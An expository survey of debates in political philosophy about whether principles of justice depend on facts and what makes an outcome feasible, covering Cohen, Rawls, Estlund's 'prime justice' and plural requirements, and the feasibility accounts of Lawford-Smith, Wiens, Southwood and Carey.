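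Critics also worry that such general principles are too vague to use. Valentini, who credits this charge to the philosopher Thomas Pogge, compares two principles. One is that states with deep racial prejudice ought to adopt affirmative action. The other, which applies wherever there are agents, is that everyone should make reasonable efforts to prevent anyone from being worse off because of bad luck. This broader principle gives little guidance about immigration or taxes until someone decides which disadvantages result from luck and which from choice, and facts alone cannot answer that further moral question. So Cohen needs more than one principle, but he could accept this without admitting that any of them rests on a fact.

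Valentini, citing Pogge and the political theorist David Miller, also contrasts Cohen's ambitions with the more modest project of finding principles for beings like us in circumstances like ours. Cohen found it "bewildering" to say what principles would suit creatures who lived for only 24 hours but were otherwise like human adults. Mandle concludes that we will learn more about justice if we take some facts for granted.

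That is sensible advice about method, but a principle can be about human beings without resting on the fact that they exist. Pogge (2008), in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must hold before it applies. He thinks Cohen would probably accept basic principles that mention facts. Rossi, in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, rejects Cohen's conclusion altogether. He argues that denying that basic principles rest on facts about what is possible requires an unsatisfactory account of how principles lead to political judgements.

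### Do Cohen and Rawls differ only over a word?

Cohen and Rawls could agree about every law a society should pass. Cohen could accept Rawls's principles but call them good rules of regulation rather than principles of justice, so some philosophers think the two disagree only about the word "justice". Valentini replies that the word matters because people usually think justice gives them rights and is especially urgent. If justice is only one value among many, it is less clear why philosophers should give it so much attention.

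Mandle adds that Rawls gave fair terms between free and equal citizens priority over aims such as glorifying God or preserving a culture, and never treated justice as a compromise among all the values that bear on a law. Bertram, defending Cohen in reply to Mandle, says that the "fair" terms produced by Rawls's procedure already give up some fairness for stability and publicity. A society may be right to accept slightly less fairness for much more stability, but it should admit that it is doing so.

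Cohen and Rawlsians have a real disagreement about what people can complain of. Suppose the transfer scheme is the fairest that a government could run, and it misses a poor family with a good roof. A Rawlsian could say that the family has been treated justly. Cohen would say that it has less than its due, even though no official could have known. If the officials later find out, then on Cohen's view they have an injustice to correct, while the Rawlsian could hold that they need only adopt a better rule from then on.

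Cohen's distinction also weakens one of his earlier criticisms. He had accused Rawls of inconsistency for applying the difference principle, which permits only inequalities that benefit the worst off, to institutions but not to personal choices. Johannsen argues that this accusation fails if the difference principle is only a rule of regulation.

### What follows for feasibility

If Cohen's argument succeeds, showing that a society cannot meet a basic principle of justice does not refute the principle. It can show only that the principle does not require anyone to meet it now, or that a different rule would do more good. The principle may still affect what people should do because, as *Cohen on rescuing justice from the difference principle (ch. 4)* (2009) argues, it gives them reasons that they have to weigh against other reasons. People can also return to the principle when new technology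 or better institutions make more possible.

The argument does not show that basic principles are demanding or egalitarian. "People may give their own interests some extra weight" could be a basic principle that rests on no fact. Cohen himself allowed people to pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent. He objected to the much larger inequalities that arise when talented people hold out for extra pay, but that objection needs a separate moral argument, which the four steps do not provide.

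Rawls could accept all four steps and keep much of his theory. He could say that a society should never impose terms that people would be unable to honour in good faith. This principle does not rest on any fact about human nature, since it would apply equally to saints, who could honour almost anything. But what it permits for human beings would depend heavily on how much they can bear.

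## Can a standard be correct if no society will ever meet it?

Cohen thought that no limit on what people can do counts against a basic principle of justice. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) defends a more modest claim. He grants, for the sake of argument, that justice cannot require what a society is unable to do, but denies that it can require only what a society is likely to do. He argues that a theory of social justice could be true even if its standard is so high that there is "little or no chance" of any society ever meeting it, and that this is "no defect" in the theory.

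In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2019) claims that justice might be out of reach, not that it is. He offers no theory of what justice requires.

He is also defending principles, not practical proposals. A principle, in his sense, is a claim about what a society ought to do. Anyone who makes a proposal recommends something and implies that the conditions for its being worthwhile will hold. In one of his examples, from the political theorist Joseph Carens, people earn as much as they can before tax, as if they were going to keep it, and the tax system then gives everyone the same income. Perhaps a society ought to set up this system and live by it. But Pénigaud points out in *Les vertus de l'utopie* that doctors might refuse to work as hard as they would have for extra pay. If they did, a government that introduced the system anyway would leave patients without care. The proposal would then be bad,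 though the principle might still be true.

### From "will not" to "cannot"

People often reject a demanding theory of justice on the grounds that human nature and history show no society will ever satisfy it. They argue that nobody has to do the impossible, so the theory is false.

Estlund replies that this argument confuses what people will not do with what they cannot do. He will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he could easily do it. Similarly, most people could follow the fair-share rule for ending extreme poverty but will not.

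Even critics of Estlund accept that people's unwillingness to meet a standard does not refute it. In *Against Utopianism*, Enoch (2018) imagines telling a man that he ought to save a drowning child. If the man answers "I can't", he may have refuted the claim. If he answers "I'm not gonna", his reply barely makes sense. Enoch also compares Estlund's view with a distinction that utilitarians draw. They think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, but they do not advise people to calculate well-being before every act, because calculating takes time and effort. Similarly, a standard of justice can be correct without being a good rule for choosing policies.

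In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) grants that it would be good news if the correct theory turned out to be one that people will satisfy. But he thinks someone who adopts an easier standard because people are more likely to meet it is not reasoning about morality at all. He also holds that a requirement still applies to people who cannot bring themselves to comply, such as a man too lazy to take out his rubbish.

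### Which "ought", whose "can", and when?

Everyone in this dispute appeals to the principle that ought implies can, but not always in the same sense. "Ought" may express a moral requirement, which is how Estlund uses it. It may also only evaluate a situation, as when we say that Tom, starving on an island that nobody can reach, ought to have food. This sense clearly does not imply that anyone can help him. Finally, "ought" may express what it makes sense for someone to decide to do, which philosophers call the deliberative "ought". This sense may imply more than ability, since there is little point in deciding to do something you know you will never go through with.

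The principle also has to specify who must act and when. In *Political Feasibility is Political*, Spiekermann argues that its most plausible version covers a specific individual at a specific moment, whereas political theorists usually care about groups and change over generations. A finance minister who cannot get cash to every poor household by Friday does not have to do so, but her country might still have to spend twenty years building the registers and payment systems that would make it possible. Spiekermann concludes that the principle does not apply to most political theory. Theorists should instead defend their choice of which facts to hold fixed, and some of their reasons will be moral.

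This is a useful warning against trying to refute a theory by citing the principle alone, but it may go too far. If no group of people could ever achieve something, it is hard to see how they could have a duty to achieve it.

People can also make themselves unable to do what they ought. In *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction*, Southwood discusses a man who makes sure, perhaps with the help of a robot, that any attempt he makes to take out the rubbish will fail. Southwood finds it at least as plausible that this man still ought to take it out as that a lazy man ought to. He cites the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's observation that we blame drunk drivers for crashes they could not avoid, because their inability was their own fault.

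Estlund answers that the way people talk supports the principle at least as well. If someone tells the driver that he ought to have steered away, he might say, "I couldn't, I was asleep." It would be bizarre to reply that he ought to have done it anyway. The driver did wrong by driving drunk, and Estlund thinks this is enough to explain the blame. The crash makes him responsible for more, but not a worse offender than a drunk driver who got home safely.

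Several research teams have tested whether ordinary moral judgement follows the principle that "ought" implies "can". Their experiments can show how people use words like "ought" and "blame", which matters if a philosopher defends the principle only by appealing to common sense. They cannot settle whether the principle is true, because ordinary judgements may conflict or be mistaken. Estlund does not need the principle. If it is false, justice might require even the impossible, and the fact that a society will never meet a standard would count even less against that standard.

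Southwood argues that Estlund holds three claims that do not fit together: that principles of justice may be wildly unrealistic, that they cannot require the impossible, and that proposals must be realistic. If "ought" is meant in its deliberative sense, Southwood argues, a principle fails when people cannot bring themselves to follow it, so the first claim is false. If it is meant in its moral sense, he thinks the rubbish and driving cases cast doubt on the second claim. Estlund keeps the moral sense and finds those cases unconvincing.

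Southwood doubts the third claim because a state can often pass a law that its citizens will ignore. Estlund replies that a proposal must be realistic about whatever would make it worthwhile, which is often compliance. Southwood also notes that speed limits can be worth having even if drivers will not fully obey them. Estlund's version of the claim is consistent with this, since a speed limit is worthwhile if enough drivers slow down.

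### Requirements that concede wrongdoing

It may still seem strange to call a principle a requirement if acting on it would be disastrous. To explain how it could be one, Estlund uses the case of Professor Procrastinate, which the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986. An editor asks the professor to review a book. He ought to accept and write the review, and he is able to. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it. Declining would be better than that, because the editor could then ask someone else.

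So the professor ought to accept and write, but given that he will not write, he arguably ought to decline. Estlund calls the first requirement "non-concessive" and the second "concessive", because the second takes a failure for granted.

The requirement that the professor accept and write takes priority over the requirement that he decline. Accepting and writing would remove the requirement to decline, which existed only because he was going to fail to write, whereas declining would still leave him in breach of the requirement to accept and write. Estlund calls this the primacy of the non-concessive. He does not mean that people must work out the non-concessive requirement first, as Rawls thought they must begin with ideal theory.

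The case assumes that the professor can have a duty to both accept and write without having a duty to accept. Some philosophers disagree because they think anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. Estlund says he can state his argument either way.

He applies the same reasoning to a society that ought to "Build and Comply" with certain institutions. Suppose the fairest tax system relies on people to report their own incomes and employs very few inspectors. The society should build this system if people would report honestly, but if 40% of them would cheat, it should probably build something else. In that case, a critic who says that introducing the system would be a disaster is right about what to build, but has not refuted the claim that the society ought to both build the system and report honestly. If people could be honest and choose to cheat, they are failing to do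 something justice requires.

### Justice among people who do no wrong

A requirement to build and comply with just institutions may still assume that other wrongs will continue, such as cruelty within families. In *Prime Justice*, Estlund (2017) describes a requirement that assumes no wrongdoing, which he calls the global prime requirement. It is that all individuals and groups act as they morally ought to, given that all the others do too. He calls the part that concerns a society's main institutions "prime justice" and argues that it has the best claim to be full justice.

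The people in this scenario do everything that morality requires, but they need not do more, and their interests still conflict. Two families may each need the same scarce medicine for a dying relative, and both may fight hard for it without doing wrong. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?* raises a question about the book: why would people who never act wrongly need a state? Estlund's answer is that they might need one to settle such disputes, and sometimes to enforce the settlement. Other familiar rules would lapse. For example, it would no longer be wrong to leave a borrowed bicycle unlocked, because there would be no thieves.

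In the nineteenth century Henry Sidgwick criticised Herbert Spencer for doing ethics in this way. Sidgwick thought that nobody could find out which rules would suit morally perfect people, and that the rules would be little use to the rest of us even if somebody did. Estlund compares this reasoning to looking for lost keys where the light is good rather than where you dropped them. He also thinks we know more about prime justice than Sidgwick feared. For example, cruelty does not seem to be wrong only because someone else is behaving badly.

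Estlund's main argument for treating prime justice as full justice is that any other stopping point would be arbitrary. If we take some bigotry as given when we define justice, it is unclear why we should choose a moderate amount rather than an extreme one. A critic could propose the amount that will actually exist, but that standard might count segregated schools as just. If mobs would attack any school that taught black and white children together, separate schools might be the safest arrangement available, yet few people would call them just.

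Rawls offers a less arbitrary stopping point than these. He assumes that everyone complies with the principles of justice, but not that they are blameless in other ways. Estlund can answer that a requirement to be blameless in those ways too is more basic, because it makes fewer concessions to people's moral failings. That shows which requirement comes first, but not which should be called "justice". Estlund says he does not object if someone calls prime justice something beyond justice, as long as they accept that it exists.

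Prime justice might also be easier to reach than it sounds, because people who will never be morally flawless might still build institutions that satisfy the principles suited to flawless people. Those principles could also be right for flawed people, in which case Estlund calls them "robust". He suggests that Rawls's principles might be robust, because he sees nothing in Rawls's argument for them that depends on people behaving badly. Cohen's complaint about talented people who hold out for extra pay gives some reason to doubt this, at least for the difference principle.

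### Objections to prime justice

Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord object that assuming away the conditions we face is just as arbitrary as taking them into account. Critics also often object that principles for flawless people are not for us. Estlund replies that prime justice is part of what real people ought to do, and compares this to saving for retirement. Someone who has saved too little may now need to save more than she otherwise would have, but she also ought to have saved enough from the beginning. The second requirement still applies to her, even though it doesn't help her plan this month's budget.

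Enoch wonders why Estlund removes only moral failings. People also reason badly and neglect their own interests, so Estlund could also ask about a "super-prime" justice for people without these faults. Estlund answers that he has no general theory of idealizing. He is asking whether one moral requirement should take violations of other moral requirements for granted, and bad reasoning as such is not a moral violation. The line between bad reasoning and moral failing may be hard to draw in practice. An official who believes a false stereotype because he never checked it has made an error of reasoning, but many would also call his failure to check a moral failing.

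Enoch's more important objection is that politics involves many people. Suppose Professor Procrastinate has an assistant who answers his letters. The professor's laziness does not excuse him, but it is a very good reason for the assistant to decline the review. The assistant is not making up for any failure of his own, so his duty is not concessive as the professor's is. Enoch thinks most worries about feasibility are of this kind. People who call Marxism unrealistic, for instance, may mean that a state should not design institutions for selfless citizens when its citizens are selfish. Enoch says Estlund has been "winning the battle" but "losing the war", because he has shown only that people cannot excuse themselves with "I'm not gonna".

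Estlund agrees with Enoch about the assistant and the state. He considers it obvious that a government should not build institutions that will fail because citizens ignore them. He denies only that such questions make up all of political philosophy or have a privileged place in it. Philosophers can also ask what we ought to do together as a society. Estlund and Enoch are closer than Enoch's military metaphor suggests. But Enoch is right that a legislature deciding on a tax system mostly faces questions like the assistant's, and Estlund's thesis does not answer them.

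### A wrong that nobody commits

A society may not be the kind of thing that can have duties. The professor can decide to accept and write, but a society of millions has no single mind that can decide to build and comply. Its government can build the institutions, but each citizen decides whether to comply, and what each citizen ought to do may depend on what the others will do. So it is unclear who has the duty to build and comply.

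Estlund shows that this problem is not peculiar to prime justice with a case about two doctors. A patient will die painlessly unless Dr Slice operates and Dr Patch stitches the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, he will die in agony. Both doctors intend to go golfing whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, because no one will stitch. Patch has nothing to stitch. In a real hospital, each could phone the other, and failing to phone might be an ordinary wrong, but here a call would make no difference. Many people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient. Estlund points out that three plausible claims about the case cannot all be true:

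1. It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
2. If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
3. No agent in this case had an obligation to act differently.

Someone could reject the first claim and call the death terrible but not wrong. Someone else could reject the third and look for a fault in one of the doctors. Estlund rejects the second. He thinks the doctors are under a "plural requirement", which applies to a set of actions by different people without being any one person's obligation. It is a plural requirement that Slice cuts and Patch stitches if:

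1. if Slice cuts, Patch has an obligation to stitch;
2. if Patch stitches, Slice has an obligation to cut;
3. it ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches.

The first two conditions are not enough. On an empty island with no traffic laws, each driver ought to keep to the left if the other does, but nothing is wrong if both keep to the right. Only the doctors meet the third condition, because it ought to be the case that they save the patient.

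Stemplowska doubts that the doctors are able to save the patient. She compares them to two strangers in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, who will save someone's life if they press the same number. They cannot communicate, and if they choose at random, they have one chance in a thousand. Estlund agrees that the strangers are unable to save anyone, because neither knows which button to press. But Slice and Patch each know what to do and how to do it. Neither loses the ability to do their part because the other won't do theirs, just as a violinist can still play her part in a duet if the pianist decides to stay at home.

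The third condition is harder to defend. Southwood argues that a claim about what ought to be the case is not addressed to anyone and makes no demands. When such a claim is unfulfilled, the world is not as it should be, but no one has necessarily done anything wrong. If both doctors are on the golf course, the first two conditions require nothing of either, and only the third can explain why the patient's death is wrong. Estlund says he has not yet defined the "ought" in that condition.

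His account distinguishes this patient from one with an untreatable disease, whom no doctor would have an obligation to operate on if another stitched. It gives less support to the claim that anybody has wronged the patient. Estlund was still working on the problem in 2024. According to *Structural Injustice, and the Piacular*, he asked in the journal *Ethics* how a social structure could be wrong, and not just bad, apart from any wrongs that individuals commit.

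Some demanding standards don't depend on the answer. If Norway pays its fair share towards ending poverty, the money helps some people even if no other country gives anything, so each donor can have an ordinary duty to pay. The puzzle arises for institutions that are useless or harmful unless people do their part, such as a tax system that relies on honest reporting. If there are no plural requirements and a society is not itself an agent, Estlund can still say that having honest taxpayers under that system would be better than what we have, but he would need another explanation of why a society that fails to achieve this has done something wrong.

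## What makes a political outcome feasible?

Political philosophers often dismiss one another's theories as infeasible, but until recently few of them had asked what the charge means. The question matters for Estlund's argument, which depends on what counts as being unable to do something. Most accounts place feasibility somewhere between possibility and likelihood. They disagree most about people who would succeed if they tried but cannot bring themselves to try, and about outcomes that no single person or group controls.

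### Possible but not feasible

On the simplest account, an outcome is feasible if the laws of logic and nature allow it. This is far too broad. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood points out that no law of nature stops him from resolving the Israeli-Palestinian conflict single-handed, but doing so is plainly not feasible for him.

The simple account leaves out the need for an agent who could bring the outcome about. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, imagines a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. One picker could not save the harvest however hard she worked, but a fruit-pickers' union could. A crowd of strangers could do it only if they had some way to decide as a group and coordinate their work. Lawford-Smith says the harvest is still feasible even if the nearest union is several countries away, although flying the pickers in may cost more than the grapes are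 worth.

Some philosophers would disagree with her about the distant union, because they define the feasible as what people can achieve without undue cost. Southwood objects that people rightly ignore infeasible options when deciding what to do, whereas a very costly option may deserve serious thought if every alternative is costlier. In an experiment he ran with Matthew Lindauer, people were reluctant to call a very costly option feasible, but making the costs explicit could remove their reluctance. This suggests that they had been using "infeasible" to hint at the costs.

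### Hard and soft constraints

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith proposed two tests of feasibility. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin 2017) quotes both in full. Under the binary test, an outcome is feasible for an agent only if bringing it about is compatible with every hard constraint. Under the scalar test, feasibility is a matter of degree, and one outcome is more feasible than another if the agent concerned would be more likely to bring it about by trying, given the soft constraints.

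A hard constraint rules out an outcome altogether. The laws of logic and physics are hard constraints for everyone at all times. Lawford-Smith also counts limits that hold only for a while or only for some people. For example, a builder cannot spend more than he can raise by the deadline, and someone who speaks only English cannot give a speech in Portuguese tomorrow.

A soft constraint makes success less likely, but people can work around it or gradually weaken it. The main examples are economic systems, political institutions and culture, including religion. A few hundred years ago, someone might reasonably have asked whether the abolition of slavery was feasible. The laws and customs that supported slavery were formidable obstacles, but they turned out to be soft constraints.

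Lawford-Smith thinks the scalar test is more useful than the binary one. The binary test has to be weak, since a strict one might lead people to give up on very good outcomes too early. But a weak test excludes almost nothing that political philosophers propose. The scalar test lets us weigh how feasible an outcome is against how good it would be and how risky it is to pursue. For example, a 10% chance of saving 100 lives saves more people on average than a 90% chance of saving five.

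She does not count effort as a constraint on feasibility. A man who stages his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage may need all his time and money to do it, but he can do it. Betting all your money on black at a casino is easy, yet your chance of doubling it is slightly less than half. People who call a reform infeasible because it would be hard work are confusing the effort it takes with its chance of success.

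### Keeping an outcome, and reaching it later

Lawford-Smith argues that feasibility includes both reaching an outcome, which she calls accessibility, and maintaining it, which she calls stability. If a government abolished fuel subsidies by decree on Monday and restored them on Friday after riots, the outcome would be accessible but not stable. Lawford-Smith cites Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit, who urged philosophers to look for arrangements that ordinary people can sustain.

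Wiens, in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, rejects the requirement that a feasible outcome be stable. Balancing a spinning top on its point is feasible, he notes, even though a nudge will knock it over. In his view, stability is something we usually want from an outcome but forget to mention. This disagreement mostly disappears once people say how long the outcome should last, as Lawford-Smith suggests they should. For example, it was feasible to end the subsidies for four days, but perhaps not for ten years.

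Feasibility also depends on how long people have to reach the outcome. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class now and speak it later. Citizens who have not registered cannot vote today, but if registering takes only a short online form, it would be odd to call it infeasible for them to vote in next month's election. Lawford-Smith therefore includes a time limit in her definition of feasibility.

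A time limit does not solve the problem when the later ability depends on what other people choose. Every country could take steps that would end world poverty if all the others did the same. Lawford-Smith does not want to call the end of poverty feasible on that ground, because doing so ignores how hard it is to get countries to act together. She therefore always asks for whom an outcome is feasible. For Norway, other donors' behaviour is part of the circumstances, and nothing Norway can do makes the end of poverty likely.

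This explains why ending poverty has low feasibility for Norway, but not why it should fail the binary test. Lawford-Smith's own version of that test requires only an action with a chance of success, however small, and a generous and persuasive Norway would presumably have one. So ending poverty seems feasible for Norway in the binary sense, which supports her complaint that the binary test rules out little.

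### What would happen if someone tried

Southwood observes that an Australian invasion of Tuvalu is feasible, even though it is virtually certain not to happen. Likewise, a standard set at, say, the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go is defined by likelihood, and does not by itself establish what anyone is able to do.

Brennan and Southwood proposed in 2007 that an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed by trying. This is the conditional probability account, and its central quantity is

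P(outcome | the agent tries),

the probability of the outcome given that the agent tries to bring it about. Lawford-Smith's version uses the probability given the best action available to the agent. Breaking a window is highly feasible for someone with a brick, even though she would fail if she merely stared at it. Lawford-Smith assumes that the agent acts because she does not want people to escape their obligations merely by refusing to do anything.

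Suppose a government is considering two reforms, neither of which will happen unless the government tries to bring it about. Reform A is a tax on capital, which would very probably work but which ministers dislike. Reform B is a job-training scheme, which ministers like but which would probably fail.

| | Chance of success if tried | Chance that the government tries | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
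| Reform A | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Reform B | 30% | 50% | 15% |

Reform A is much more feasible for the government, yet reform B is almost nineteen times as likely to happen.

The order can change if we ask about a different agent. Suppose a charity could run one campaign that raised the government's chance of trying reform A from 1% to 5%, or another that raised its chance of trying reform B from 50% to 60%. For the charity, the ministers' reluctance is a soft constraint like any other, so reform A has a feasibility of 4% and reform B has 18%. But the charity can't choose a campaign from these figures alone, because it also needs to know how much difference each campaign would make. The first would add 3.2 percentage points to the chance of reform A, and the second would add 3 points to that of reform B. If the two reforms are equally valuable and the campaigns cost the same, the charity would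 do slightly more good by campaigning for reform A, even though it is less feasible.

### When trying is the obstacle

Southwood and Gilabert later raised a problem for the conditional probability account. They imagine that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish. Someone is drowning among harmless jellyfish. Phelps would easily save them if he tried, but his fear makes him incapable of trying. The account implies that the rescue is feasible for him, which many people find hard to believe.

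Lawford-Smith allows that very strong pathologies can make an action less feasible. She treats trying as a mental act, so a person may try to move and be unable to. This reply works if Phelps resolves to go into the water and then freezes at the edge, but not if his phobia prevents him from even forming the intention.

Wiens thinks the problem goes well beyond phobias, because decent and sensible people can also face barriers to trying. Suppose the tax on capital will work only if neighbouring countries adopt it too. They probably would, so the reform has an 80% chance of success. But the ministers have no assurance of this, and if they went first and nobody followed, investors would leave and the state might be unable to pay pensions. Conscientious ministers might be too frightened to try. Wiens suggests that something like this happened between the two world wars, when international economic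 cooperation broke down.

The conditional probability account gives reform A the same 80% whether the ministers are greedy or afraid for their pensioners. Wiens thinks this doesn't match how people use the word "feasible". Lawford-Smith could answer that she keeps feasibility separate from risk, so the reform is feasible but dangerous. That answer seems right for a government that weighs the danger and decides against the tax, but it is less convincing for one that is too afraid to consider it.

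Wiens also argues that ordinary yes-or-no claims about feasibility are stricter than the binary test. When Nigeria's president Goodluck Jonathan said in 2012 that it was not feasible to start continental free trade in Africa by 2017, he meant that conditions on the continent would not be suitable, not that free trade would break the laws of physics. Wiens has a fair point about usage, but he makes Lawford-Smith's hard constraints sound more remote from politics than they are, since they include the absolute limits of a budget or a workforce.

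### Wiens's feasibility frontier

Wiens starts from the "production possibility frontier" in economics, which marks the combinations of goods that a country could produce with its limited labour, machinery and raw materials. He extends the idea to everything people need to change a society. These "all-purpose resources" include money, technology, human abilities, working institutions and people's capacity to be motivated. On his account, a state of affairs is feasible only if people can obtain the resources it requires.

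People can convert some resources into others. A government can spend money on training officials, or use its institutions to encourage habits that make later reforms easier. But every such conversion has limits, and whatever the government uses for one purpose is unavailable for another. Suppose its tax office has 100 trained officials, a tax reform needs 70 and a national survey of poverty needs 60. The government could do either, but it cannot do both at once unless it first finds 30 more officials. Hamlin calls this the problem of co-feasibility, and philosophers easily miss it when they assess proposals one at a time.

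Wiens describes the world at any time by four features: the stock of resources (r), the ways people can convert one resource into another (v), the causal processes by which they use resources to change society (c), and the state of society itself (s). An outcome is feasible only if it occurs in at least one possible future that begins with the actual values of all four. Economic and technological limits therefore rule out some futures, just as the laws of physics do.

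Some philosophers argue that if an ideal is infeasible now, people may have a duty to make it feasible. Wiens thinks this makes no sense on his account. If a long series of reforms could make the ideal achievable, then some possible future leads from the present to the ideal, so the ideal is already feasible by his test.

That also makes the test more permissive than it first appears. The frontier may exclude a great deal over a few years, but over several centuries people could convert their resources so many times that it is hard to name a social arrangement they could definitely never reach.

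The main counterexample involves luck. Southwood could possibly win ten different lotteries in one day, starting from exactly the resources he has now, but nobody would call this feasible. Wiens accepts that flukes are not feasible, and he offers his test only as a necessary condition, so the case shows that the account is incomplete rather than false. Southwood also notes that Wiens explains motivational resources by what people have the capacity to be motivated to do. This does not settle whether the frightened ministers are able to try, because "capacity" raises the same puzzle as "feasible".

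### Long-term goals beyond the frontier

Wiens uses his account to argue that reformers should not adopt an ideally just society as their long-term goal. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that people have a duty to bring about the best world they can reach.

If the ideal is out of reach, the best reachable world has to develop from our present resources and institutions, while the ideal would have developed from different ones. We have no reason to expect the two to be alike until we have studied both. Adopting the ideal's principles would not solve the problem, because the same principle can produce different results in different circumstances. For example, strict equality does little harm in a society where people work just as hard without extra pay, but it may leave everyone poorer where they don't.

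People should aim for the ideal if it is within reach, but they are justified in doing so only once they have shown that it is probably not out of reach. In both cases they need a thorough study of what is feasible. Wiens thinks people cannot carry out such a study when the ideal is radically different from the present and far in the future, because too many factors interact and early choices can close off later ones. He concludes that we cannot reasonably expect to reach the best feasible world by aiming at an ideal.

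He recommends that reformers start from social failures instead. They should look for conditions that are worse than some known alternative, find the causes, compare remedies, and choose one that seems to leave room for further progress. For extreme poverty, this might mean finding out which poor households a cash transfer misses and why.

Critics of this approach worry that a series of small improvements could leave a society stuck in a mediocre state. Wiens admits the danger but says that people who aim at an ideal face it too, since they can see no further ahead. This is a reasonable answer, although his own advice to leave room for progress also requires some guess about where progress might lead. His argument is strongest against anyone who is confident that a distant ideal is the right destination. It does not show that people should ignore a distant goal that they think would be extremely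 good and that they have a modest chance of reaching. It also does not affect nearer goals, or the use of an ideal to judge how good a society is, which Wiens treats as a separate matter.

### What is worth deliberating about

In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood approaches these disagreements by asking what people use claims about feasibility for. He does not try to settle them by studying how people use the word, because competent English speakers use "feasible" in several incompatible ways and he doubts that a survey of their habits would resolve anything important.

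Southwood thinks people use judgments about feasibility for more than ruling out duties. If a country cannot eliminate poverty, it would be inappropriate for its government to decide either to eliminate poverty or not to, because there is no decision to make. The absence of a duty does not explain this, since people can sensibly deliberate about things they have no duty to do, such as giving all their money to Oxfam.

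Southwood therefore proposes that feasibility claims serve to determine which actions are worth deliberating about. A surfer recovering from a bad accident may wonder whether to take up surfing again. Her enjoyment counts in favour and the danger counts against. The feasibility of surfing does not count on either side, but if surfing were not feasible for her, she would have nothing to decide. Southwood compares this with legal jurisdiction. Australia can pass good or bad laws about mopeds in Australia, but an Australian law about skateboarding helmets in New Zealand would have no legal force.

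Whether something is worth deliberating about in this sense depends on the facts, not on what people believe. For example, rescuers who don't know that ten trapped miners are already dead may reasonably plan how to save them, but in Southwood's view they are deliberating about something that is not a real option.

An action is outside a person's options if an insurmountable obstacle prevents her from doing it, from deciding to do it, or from bringing it about by her decision. This account seems to handle all the cases that trouble the others. Australia's government could decide to invade Tuvalu, and its decision would lead to an invasion. Phelps's phobia prevents him from deciding to enter the water. Someone may decide to win ten lotteries, but if she wins them, her decision will not be the reason.

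Southwood's account does not say how strong a fear must be before it is insurmountable, so the frightened ministers remain a hard case. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, also objects that people appeal to feasibility while they are deliberating. A government that has already agreed to consider both reforms may still choose the tax on capital because it is more feasible. Southwood could reply that such a government is comparing chances of success and should say so, but he did not set out to recommend a different way of speaking.

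Southwood himself raised a further problem about institutions in his earlier paper *The feasibility issue*. Perhaps democracy could come to Equatorial Guinea only if institutions and social norms grew gradually, without any person or group establishing democracy. We could still sensibly ask whether it is feasible there, but no one would be in a position to deliberate about whether to bring it about. The deliberative account can make sense of claims about states of affairs only by translating them into claims about what someone can do, and Southwood found such a translation implausible in this case.

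### Many meanings and many uses

Perhaps each account is right about one meaning of "feasible". On a "multivocal" view of feasibility, a claim that something is feasible is incomplete until the speaker indicates which facts she is holding fixed. Suppose someone asks whether her country could let citizens vote directly on every national law. The answer is probably no if she holds fixed the present parties, electoral system and public opinion, but it may be yes if she holds fixed only human nature and existing technology, and neither answer is uniquely correct.

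Which facts to treat as fixed depends on the decision. A small party deciding whether to spend next year looking for votes in parliament should take the other parties as they are. If it is planning a twenty-year campaign to change public opinion, it should not treat public opinion as fixed.

In each of these meanings, an outcome is feasible if it is possible, given the fixed facts, for the agent to bring it about reliably and through her own competence. The competence condition excludes flukes, as when someone with no medical training happens to make exactly the movements that brain surgery requires.

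If this is right, nobody can refute a theory of justice just by calling it infeasible. The critic has to say which facts she is holding fixed and why the theory should respect them, much as Spiekermann recommended. The multivocal view doesn't settle which facts to hold fixed, so people who disagreed about feasibility will now disagree about that choice. This disagreement is at least easier to discuss, because a critic who treats voters' present opinions as permanent has to say so.

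Carey reaches a similar pluralism by looking at why people make feasibility judgements. He accepts Southwood's view that these judgements help people decide what is worth discussing, but says people also use them to allocate blame, to predict what will happen, and to compare a proposal with similar ones that have worked elsewhere.

Carey gives the example of activists who want to abolish capital punishment. They have good reason to believe that appeals to human dignity will not move enough voters, but that complaints about the cost of executions might. Voters could respond to appeals to dignity, so it may be right to blame them if they don't. The activists would still be irresponsible to plan their campaign as if voters' indifference did not matter. Blame depends on what would happen if the voters tried, but to plan the campaign, the activists need to know what voters will actually do.

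We could keep a single meaning of "feasible" by saying that the appeal to dignity is feasible for the voters but unlikely to succeed for the activists. Carey doubts that this would make discussions clearer. For prediction, though, the narrower usage seems better. English already has the word "likely", and a politician who calls a reform "not feasible" when he means that he will vote against it is presenting his own choice as an external obstacle. Carey's comparative function also looks less independent than the others. If a similar reform succeeded abroad, that is evidence that this one would work here, which helps us both predict its success and judge whether anyone could achieve it.

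### Where the choice of account matters

Hamlin regards the difference between the conditional probability account and Wiens's as relatively minor, and for many practical questions he is right. On all the accounts except Carey's predictive use, feasibility depends on who is acting and by when, and a government can fail to do what is feasible for it simply because it would rather do something else. It seldom matters whether feasibility comes in degrees, since anyone who prefers a yes or no answer can set a minimum probability of success, and people would dispute borderline cases either way.

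The accounts give different answers when many agents have to act together. Meeting the UN's aid target is feasible for a typical rich country on any of these accounts, unless something prevents its government from trying. It is much less clear whether all 34 donors could feasibly meet it in the same year. On Lawford-Smith's account, that outcome has very low feasibility for any one donor, because the other 33 are part of its circumstances, but it would be highly feasible for the donors as a group if they had a way to decide together. Wiens's test requires only one possible future in which all 34 meet the target, so the outcome may well pass. On Southwood's account, the answer depends on whether there is anyone who could deliberate about it.

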